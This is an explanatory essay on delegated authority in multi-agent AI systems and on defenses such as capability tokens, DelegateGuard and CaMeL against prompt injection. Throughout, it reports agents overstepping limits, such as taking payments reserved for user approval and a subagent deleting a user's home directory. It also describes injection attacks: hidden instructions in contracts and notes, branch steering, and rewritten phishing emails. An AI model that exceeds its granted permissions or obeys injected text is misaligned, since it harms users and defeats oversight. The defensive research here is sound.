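1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for an action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own permission covers only reading.
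5. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.
6. The payment service confirms which program is calling, but has no evidence that an outsider's text prompted the call.

The prompt injection in step 3 could not have moved money by itself, because the orchestrator could not make payments. The payment became possible in step 4, when a subagent that could make payments received the request without the limit. The subagent stayed within its own permissions, since paying invoices was its job.

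Limits also disappear when nobody is attacking. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 600 ordinary office tasks, each reserving some actions for the user's approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user agreed. They had access to the payment tool throughout.

Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 0.7% for agents working as equals and 11.7% for hierarchies, in which supervisors hand out the work. Within hierarchies, it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also finished more of the work, which helps explain why developers use them.

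More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies did not lose limits more often, but they had more agents that could act after a limit was lost.

Whether a lost limit caused harm depended heavily on which model did the work. All-Sol teams (GPT-5.6 Sol) lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of runs, but took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks under supervisors. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9%, higher than the average of about 9.4% for all-Nano teams. A company that tests its lead model by itself would miss this problem.

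A language model judged whether a limit had been preserved, while fixed rules counted the reserved actions. The tasks were synthetic, but Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

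### What the whole chain may do

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a rule that would have refused the invoice payment. List the parties in order, from the user to the agent that is about to act, and let K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ be the sets of things each may do. The last agent may do only what is in every set:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

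Suppose the user is an employee who is allowed to pay invoices of up to $500. She gave the orchestrator permission only to read invoices, while the finance subagent's credential allows payments of up to $10,000.

| Party | Read invoices | Pay invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Up to $500 |
| Orchestrator | Yes | No |
| Finance subagent | Yes | Up to $10,000 |
| Whole chain | Yes | No |

For a spending limit, the intersection is the smallest number in the chain:

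min(500, 0, 10,000) = 0

If the employee had let the orchestrator pay up to $200, the chain could pay $200, however much the subagent's credential allowed.

Tallam also requires every handoff to pass on no more permissions than the sender had. If all handoffs followed this rule, the subagent would already have the smallest set of permissions in the chain, and taking the intersection would mostly be a double check. The intersection matters when a subagent has a credential that came from somewhere else, as the $10,000 one must have.

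The intersection also prevents the orchestrator from extending a permission by passing it on. Suppose the orchestrator receives a one-hour permission at 9:00 and grants it to the subagent for an hour at 9:50. The subagent still loses the permission at 10:00, when the orchestrator's own expires.

This rule doesn't prevent every confused deputy, although Tallam argues that it does because a deputy can never do more than its caller. Whoever wrote the malicious invoice is not a link in the chain, so the rule doesn't account for what that person is entitled to. If the orchestrator had authority to pay up to $500, the rule would allow payment of a forged invoice for $480.

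The rule can also block useful work. The finance subagent may need to search for duplicates in a ledger that the employee isn't allowed to read. Hardy's compiler also needed access that its users lacked, because it recorded statistics in a file they could not write to. The firm would have to authorize the ledger search independently of the employee's permissions.

### Recording the chain and narrowing it

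A payment service can apply the intersection rule only if it receives the chain in a form it can trust. In step 6, it had only the subagent's credential.

OAuth token exchange can record the parties to a delegation. An agent presents its token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next step. The new token has a subject field for the person the agent is acting for and an actor field for the agent itself. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), actor fields can nest, so the subagent's token can list the orchestrator that delegated to it. Another field restricts who may act for whom.

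But *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a delegation chain does not limit the permissions passed down it. Tallam notes that a client may request, and receive, broader permissions than an agent earlier in the chain held. The payment service could therefore receive a token that correctly names the employee, the orchestrator and the subagent, and still allows payments of $10,000. The token proves that the authorization server issued it for those parties, but not that the employee wanted anything paid or that the orchestrator had any payment authority to pass on.

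*AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival system, claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. The standard provides the nested fields for that record, so the claim is wrong about the standard, but it would be true of a server that leaves those fields empty.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, narrow authority directly. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, without contacting the server that issued it. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains the mechanism, which relies on a function called HMAC. HMAC combines a key with some text to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

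s₀ = HMAC(secret, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "March invoices only")

The orchestrator gives the subagent the written restrictions and the code s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To remove "read only", the subagent would have to compute a code from s₀, which it doesn't have. The issuer can recompute the series of codes from its secret, so it will reject the token if any restriction is missing or altered.

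A valid macaroon proves that its authority came from the issuer and that nobody has removed a restriction. A basic one doesn't show who added each restriction or whether the agent presenting it is the intended holder. Any service that checks macaroons needs the secret and could use it to make new ones, so they work best among services that already trust one another. Biscuit, a related format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The service must also be able to check each restriction, so it can enforce "read only" but not "only what is needed for the summary".

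*AGENTCAP* (2026) adds the missing names by having every delegating agent sign its own handoff. The software that checks the token traces the chain back to the original grant, verifying each signature and each reduction in authority, and checking whether anyone has revoked a link. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves that a key was used to delegate some authority, not that a person intended the particular action that followed.

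None of these designs is yet a common standard. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed token format carries an explicit delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to decide how far to narrow each grant. In "Chain", each agent passed on a policy that it could tighten but not loosen. In "Source", a separate model turned the user's original request into a rule for every tool, stored the rules outside the team of agents, and checked each call against them.

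Chain stopped every unauthorized action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents could not predict what later steps would need, so they made the policy too strict. Source let some unauthorized actions through, but it reduced them in all six model configurations and blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. In the main tests, the researchers automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a user who read the requests might have had more protection.

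These results are evidence against having language models narrow permissions, but not against narrowing them in other ways. A fixed template, for example, might give an invoice reader the same few permissions every time. In practice, Source requires every call to pass through one checkpoint that can see the original request, and such a checkpoint is likely to exist only within a single organization.

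### DelegateGuard and the leak it cannot stop

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built such a checkpoint. In their main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a subagent. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the agents to send its terms to an outside web address.

DelegateGuard represents each agent's authority as a grant with seven fields:

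- the agent that holds it
- its purpose
- the labels of the data it covers, such as "confidential clauses"
- the permitted operations, such as reading or sending
- the permitted destinations
- how many more times the holder may delegate
- whether anyone has revoked it

An agent can create a grant for a subagent only if the grant's purpose falls within the agent's own, its labels, operations and destinations are all ones the agent already has, and it allows fewer further delegations. The orchestrator in the example may send data to the user and to internal systems, but it gives the formatter permission to send only to the user. If the formatter tries to send data to the outside address, or to create another subagent that can, the software refuses, whatever the model has read.

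In the basic test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct implementation would do the same, because each attack openly broke a rule. Of the two small models tested, Qwen2.5-7B tried to carry out 42 of the 45 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B tried to carry out 44. Larger recent models would probably resist more often, but DelegateGuard doesn't depend on the model resisting.

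A comparison of complete workflows is more informative. The researchers ran five workflows with simulated agents under five kinds of protection:

| Protection | Attacked runs that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labeled data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
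| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list. But in ten further cases, it blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, a subagent kept working after someone had canceled the task, and in the other five, a subagent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The remaining leaks all came from one workflow, in which an agent reviewed code and posted its comments publicly. An attacker could get the agent to include details of an unpublished security flaw in a comment. The 20% reflects the share of the five workflows that had a public destination, not a general failure rate. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, there were no leaks.

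Their Proposition 1 shows why tighter grants would not have helped. It applies to any monitor that decides based on who is acting, the purpose, labels, operation and destination, and whether the chain is still valid, but not on the content or amount of the data. If such a monitor permits sending data to a destination that an outsider can observe, there is some way to get a secret to that outsider with the monitor's approval.

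The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with the secret, keeping everything else the same. Nothing the monitor examines has changed, so it permits the new message too.

These leaks work only if the secret carries the same labels as the harmless message. This happens when the subagent needs the secret for its job, or when it can label data itself. DelegateGuard is designed to take labels from the systems that supply the data and to prevent a subagent from removing them, but one test let the subagent declare that its data had no labels. Better labeling would therefore stop some of these leaks, but not those by a subagent that needs the secret for its job.

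An invoice subagent that may write to suppliers has such a channel. The same permission lets it send a supplier either a question about a missing order number or a copy of the firm's price list. Something therefore has to inspect the content of its messages, but in the comparison, the filter that caught every secret also blocked four out of five legitimate tasks.

DelegateGuard also depends on the original grant, which comes from a template, a company policy or the user. When the researchers added one "convenient" outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The design therefore requires the user's confirmation or an organizational rule before a grant can include any new outside destination. An agent can hand a smaller grant to another agent without confirmation.

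### What common software leaves out

Most developers who build a team of agents today get none of this automatically. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists eight requirements for safe delegation, including permissions that can only narrow, credentials that work only for the agent they were issued to, revocation that takes effect quickly, and decisions made outside the model. The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two.

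The Model Context Protocol's specification did better, since its tokens are short-lived and tied to one server. But it has no mechanism for narrowing permissions from one agent to the next, because its authorization rules cover only the connection between a client and a server.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that combines token exchange with macaroon-style restrictions. At each handoff, it issues a new token that is narrower in scope, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in one test. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one unrestricted token.

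The researchers chose the sizes of both the environment and the tasks, so we can't infer much about real systems from the gap between 1.5 and 8,100. The more useful finding is that the subagent's reach matched the size of its task, however large the environment was. The researchers tested the broker without a live model, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

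### Stopping a chain that is already running

The user may no longer want a grant a few hours after making it, even if it was narrow enough at the time. Reid and colleagues describe orphaned subagents, which keep running unsupervised after someone shuts down the orchestrator. They recommend that an orchestrator pass any shutdown signal to its subagents. An orchestrator that crashes may not send a signal, so they also recommend a maximum lifespan for every agent and a cap on how many can run at once.

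Stopping the agents may not cancel actions they have already scheduled. Suppose the employee cancels the invoice task at noon, but the finance subagent has already scheduled a payment with the bank for five o'clock. The orchestrator acknowledges the cancellation, the subagent's process ends, and the authorization server revokes the subagent's token. If the bank checked the token only when it accepted the instruction, it will still pay at five.

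*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a small-scale test of this sequence, in which a program had an action under way when the cancellation arrived. In both runs that relied on cancellation alone, the program acknowledged the cancellation and the action still took effect. It also took effect in a run that retired the original authorization but didn't tell the receiving service to refuse actions based on it. When the receiving service did refuse them, the action failed, even after a restart. The tests used a simulated service on one machine, so they show that the order of events matters but don't show how real banks or agent platforms behave.

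A subagent may also work for several people. If the finance subagent has jobs from two employees, shutting it down when one cancels would also stop the other's payments. Leaving it running could let it finish the canceled job on the other employee's authority. Zhu and Wang tie each job to the grant that supports it. If that grant is withdrawn, the job may continue only if another valid grant is enough by itself. Their system reports "indeterminate" when a service provides no evidence either way, so it never treats silence as a successful shutdown.

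When permissions end early, there are fewer to revoke later. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of its task. The software grants access for that step, withdraws it afterwards, and blocks any later attempt to use the old permission. An invoice subagent could likewise lose access to the inbox as soon as it has extracted the amounts.

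### When hiring a subagent needs the owner's consent

There is a good case for letting agents delegate without asking anyone, provided they pass on only part of their own authority. The owner has already accepted the worst that the orchestrator could do, and a subagent with less authority cannot do anything worse. Software can check this limit exactly, unlike a tired person reading a prompt. Surapani and colleagues would require the owner's approval only for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The owner would then be asked to approve a particular payment, which they can judge, rather than a subagent with an unfamiliar name.

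This argument assumes that the subagent has no authority except what the orchestrator passed on. That is false of the finance subagent, which has its own credential. Before delegating to it, the orchestrator could not cause any payment, and afterwards it could cause one of $10,000. A macaroon marked "read only" would not prevent this, because the subagent could use its own credential instead.

Such subagents are not unusual. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to Surapani and colleagues, a collaborating agent works under the permissions attached to its role rather than a narrowed set of the permissions the user delegated. Delegating to such an agent should count as granting new authority and require the owner's consent, unless the payment service checks the whole chain and applies the intersection rule.

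A subagent from another organization raises further problems, even if it arrives with no credentials, because its own operator can give it instructions, change its model or read what it receives. Surapani and colleagues assessed an example chain across two organizations against seven requirements, including narrowing, revocation and a usable audit trail, and it met none of them. Each side could verify only the agent it dealt with directly, and revoking a permission in one organization had no effect in the other.

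The outside organization is also a new destination for the firm's data. DelegateGuard's rule would require confirmation before adding it, even though the orchestrator was only passing on a right to read. One reason, given in Proposition 1, is that the monitor can't control what messages contain once it permits sending them to an outside party.

The employee's firm could approve the outside organization once, specifying which invoices it may see and for how long, and then let the orchestrator send it work without asking again. The firm could also make the payments itself. The outside agent would return a list of proposed payments, which the firm's software would treat as information and check against its suppliers and limits. If the arrangement ended, the firm could stop sending new invoices, but the other organization would still have those it had already received.

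## CaMeL: an assistant that takes no orders from what it reads

The firm can treat an outside agent's list of payments as information only if the model handling the list doesn't obey instructions hidden in it. Training can't guarantee this, so CaMeL keeps the list away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

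### A planner, a quarantined model and an interpreter

CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 idea of splitting an assistant's work between two language models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes both designs. In the 2023 design, a planner model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the planner receives only a label such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can use that label to have the software show the user the summary, without reading the summary itself.

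A hostile email therefore can't give the planner orders, but it can still influence what the quarantined model returns. If the task is to find Bob's address, the email might get the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, and the planner would use that address without seeing it.

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this gap and added an interpreter to deal with it. Before the assistant opens any outside material, the planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools and the quarantined model. It also records where each value came from and who may receive it.

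CaMeL calls these records capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) names their two parts "Sources" and "Readers". A value inherits the sources of whatever the program derived it from, so an address taken from an untrusted email is untrusted too.

A CaMeL capability is only a tag on a piece of data. Holding the data gives nobody a right to do anything with it, whereas holding a capability in Hardy's kind of system does give a right to act. The tags are closer to Rajani and colleagues' provenance tracking. Like Hardy's capabilities, though, they are out of an attacker's reach. The interpreter stores them, so an email keeps its untrusted tag even if its sender calls it trusted.

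The tags take effect through policies. A policy is a short Python function that examines a tool call, its inputs and their tags just before the call runs. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

### A report and an altered set of notes

Suppose the manager of the small firm tells her assistant to "send the report to the person named in the meeting notes". The planner might write a program like this:

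```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the recipient's email address", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An outsider has replaced a colleague's address in the notes with his own and added a line telling the assistant to send him the payroll file as well.

The interpreter reads the notes and tags them as untrusted. The quarantined model then reads both alterations. It can't send the payroll file because it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. The program has no line that fetches the payroll file, and the notes can't add one.

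But the address that comes back is the outsider's. He didn't need a prompt injection, since a model that ignored every instruction in the notes would still report the address written there. He can't choose which file goes out, because the manager named the report herself. In Debenedetti and colleagues' example, the notes also named the document, so an attacker could have chosen both the file and the address.

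A policy can help at the last line. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes and that only the firm's staff may read the report. If the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, the outsider's address fails the check. The software can then block the email or send it only if the manager approves the address.

The outsider could get around this policy by putting in another employee's address. The report would then go to the wrong person, though still to someone entitled to read it.

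The tracking also has to work everywhere. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter lost track of some values. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. The interpreter also updated a variable's tag only when the program assigned the variable a new value. If a secret caused the program to skip the assignment, the variable could reveal the secret while still carrying a "public" tag.

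### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. Each security test combines an ordinary task, such as summarizing emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending data to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text appears where outside text naturally would, such as in an email. Fixed rules then check whether the agent took an action such as sending an email or moving money, so no language model judges the result.

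According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as an ordinary agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%, although their citation for this figure leads to a different paper. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker controlled.

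CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on the whole benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off. The attack figures cover only completed runs.

| Test | Policies | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | Not stated | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
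| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Both teams were presenting rival designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. Still, the banking results suggest that the policies caused much of the lost work. Most attacks failed even without the policies. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan already contains a step the attacker could misuse, such as a payment.

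CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output under CaMeL as without a defense.

Some recent models resist AgentDojo's attacks on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks from a version of the benchmark for teams of agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defense. But a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite emails meant to get an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message its user hadn't authorized. Rewriting raised the success rate from 0.67% to 96.7%. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which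 the user gave permission, but CaMeL's planner would never have read that message.

### What CaMeL's successors changed

Giving every agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL still lets an injected instruction pass from one agent to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's planner never sees this instruction, but the orchestrator's program pastes the summary, with the instruction in it, into a request to a notification agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the attacker's text and adds a step to send the email.

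Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the tags stay attached to the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without a defense, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. The researchers set no policies, so these figures measure only whether outsiders could change the plan.

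In a separate test on 112 industrial tasks, separate copies of CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced those two models' rate by less than one further point. Models that plan better seem to cope better with writing a program in advance.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to plan for, because the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possibilities, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". Their plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. In one test, the agent clicked an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice and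 was taken to the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked against this version of CaMeL in 87.8% of 74 test attacks. The team's design, COBRA, fixes in advance which inputs and destinations each branch may use. It reduced successful attacks to zero and still completed 97% of harmless tasks, though the same team wrote the benchmark.

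CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens and may not detect that an earlier approval is missing until the last step. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified treatment of loops may cause some safe plans to be rejected.

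Garby and colleagues rebuilt the interpreter with machine-checked proofs that secrets can't reach public outputs, except for what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules throughout. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to do what a document said.

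### "Do what Anna's email asks"

The manager, about to leave on a trip, tells her assistant to "do what Anna's email asks". If the assistant complies, Anna becomes a principal while it handles her email. The planner has to write its program before the email is read, so it has no information about whether Anna wants a meeting moved or an invoice paid. If the planner read the email first, CaMeL would lose its main protection. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the approach.

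AgentDojo hardly tests whether an agent can revise its plan after reading something. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require this. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. GPT-4o completed 53% without a defense. The test put CaMeL at a disadvantage in one respect, because Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation.

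When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could match any instruction in the file to the corresponding tool. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it let whoever wrote the file use every tool. With the policies off, attacks through the file succeeded.

### Refusing, asking or granting

Refusing is the safest response, but it blocks legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the assistant can't check the approval, it can't tell a true claim from a false one. If it pays such claims with probability p, it pays a share p of the false ones and rejects a share 1 − p of the true ones, so lowering one kind of error raises the other. Only more evidence, such as an answer from the department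 head, can reduce both.

If the assistant refuses, the manager may also paste Anna's email into the chat as her own request. The planner would then read the whole email, including anything an outsider had added to it. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's message is harmless.

The assistant could instead ask the manager to approve a revised plan. The quarantined model would turn Anna's email into a list of proposed actions in a fixed format, and the interpreter would hold them until the manager agreed. The manager would need to see the actual recipients and amounts, because an attacker could influence a summary written by the model. If she approves the plan, the orders come from her, and Anna never becomes a principal. A check like CaMeLoT's could reject plans that break the firm's rules before they reach the manager.

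This works well for a single email with two or three requests. If Anna's email refers to a document with further instructions, the manager has to approve another plan, and she may be unavailable. A model could approve the changes in her place. DRIFT, another defense in Li and colleagues' tests, uses an automatic validator to adjust its initial plan. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of the attacks, so it recovered some of the lost work but gave up the guarantee.

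The manager could also grant Anna a limited set of actions before the assistant opens the email. For example, she might let it move meetings and send meeting papers to colleagues. The quarantined model would translate the email into requests, and the interpreter would compare each one with the grant:

| Request in Anna's email | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Move Thursday's meeting to Friday | Moves it |
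| Send the agenda to Tom, a colleague | Sends it |
| Pay the caterer £300 | Holds it for the manager |
| Do whatever Tom asks next | Refuses, because Anna can't pass on her authority |

Randori already has a simple form of this. Its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted for the task, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. The planner does this before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't use that data to get more of it endorsed. Without endorsement, the number of completed banking runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

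Endorsement is safest when the data can take only a few values. If Anna can choose one of eight free times for a meeting, her email controls log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the worst outcome is a badly timed meeting. An email that supplies a bank account number and an amount controls far more. In Randori's two failures, the user had asked it to follow the payment instructions in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. A list of approved payees would have stopped the payments unless the attacker's account was on it.

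Software has to enforce the grant, because models don't reliably stay within one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let a named person direct an agent on certain matters, and that person then asked for something outside them. Three leading models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. The rates fell to between 7% and 24.5% when the models had first seen the person make ordinary requests. The user had described what was allowed without listing what wasn't, as most people probably would.

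The grant also has to exclude text that Anna forwards. In another of their tests, a colleague with authority over internal tasks forwarded an email from an outsider and requested an internal task and a reply to the outsider. The user hadn't approved the reply, but GPT-5.2 sent it in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

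The instruction "Do what Anna's email asks" sets no limits, so the software needs default ones. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk for CaMeL. The assistant could read unrestricted information after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own files. Payments and messages to outsiders would need stronger approval. Under these defaults, the assistant could answer a question from Anna about the calendar at once, but her payment would wait for the manager's approval.

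Even a well-chosen grant applies to anyone who can send email from Anna's address. If a thief takes over her account, the interpreter will correctly record that the message came from her address and carry out whatever the grant allows. With the limits in the table, the thief could disrupt the manager's calendar and send meeting papers to the wrong colleague, but could not get the caterer's £300.

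## Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec: written rules for several principals

CaMeL's software limits Anna to the permissions the manager gave her. Most assistants have no such software, so when one person claims to speak for another, the model has to decide whom to obey. Developers use written rules to train their models to make this decision. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026.

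### Anthropic's three kinds of principal

Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, usually by writing standing instructions that Claude reads before a conversation begins. Users are the people who then talk to Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to trust the three in roughly that order. A person's role depends on what they are doing at the time. The manager of the small firm is an operator when she writes her assistant's standing instructions, and a user like anyone else when she later messages it in the chat.

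An operator can narrow what users may ask for, or widen it up to the operator's own level of trust. This limit resembles attenuation in a capability system, since nobody can pass on more authority than they have, but an operator can pass on all of it. If the manager writes "treat everyone in this workspace as you would treat me", Claude has grounds to take payment instructions from the newest trainee.

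She can use the same power to divide responsibilities. She could write that Anna decides on meetings but only she herself decides on payments, and Claude should then turn down a payment request from Anna. Users keep a few protections that no operator can remove. For example, Claude should tell a user when it can't help with something, even if it can't explain why, so that the user can look for help elsewhere.

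Anthropic asks Claude to be wary when a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Claude should give that text only a user's level of trust unless something verifies the claim. It can be less wary if the text asks it to be more careful, because it would usually accept that request from a user. This makes sense for a request to avoid swearing, but a forged message telling an office assistant to hold all payments could still do damage.

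Under Claude's constitution, documents, tool results and other agents' replies count only as information. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude learns only that someone may have approved. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This criticism overlooks the rule, but the rule doesn't specify how much evidence Claude needs before acting on a relayed approval.

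Anthropic generally prefers to leave questions like that to Claude's judgment. It accepts that firm rules work better when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Deciding who may approve payments seems to meet all three conditions, so an operator would be wise to write her own firm rule.

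### OpenAI's levels of authority

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from October of that year, every instruction has a level of authority:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, including those it sends in system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds a product on the model |
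| User | Instructions from the person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| None | Tool output, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages |

Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as a math tutor that only gives hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

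Text with no authority can gain some from a higher-level instruction. In another example, the developer of a shop's assistant includes a customer's preferences as quoted text and asks the model to use them for style only. The customer has written that the assistant should always thank people for shopping there and grant any shipping discount requested. The model should thank the shopper but refuse the discount. The developer has given the customer's text authority over a small matter, much as the manager might let Anna move a meeting by email.

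Users often implicitly authorize a model to follow instructions from other sources. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably expects it to follow the project's README file and the relevant comments in the code. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in such material that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to follow those the user clearly intended it to follow if they carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it may make its best guess and prominently tell the user that it did.

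For longer jobs, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the agent may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. Only the original user or developer may approve a change to the scope. Creating subagents is listed with hacking and deception as a high-risk activity that needs explicit authorization. Subagents must work under the same scope as the agent that created them and must obey requests to stop.

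If a subagent reports that the user has agreed to a bigger budget, the report can't change the scope, because the subagent is neither the original user nor the developer.

"The same scope" is a looser limit than the narrowing that protects an invoice task passed down a chain. It could let a subagent that only formats a summary keep the orchestrator's whole budget. But OpenAI also asks for scopes with as little access as possible, so a developer could still give the subagent less.

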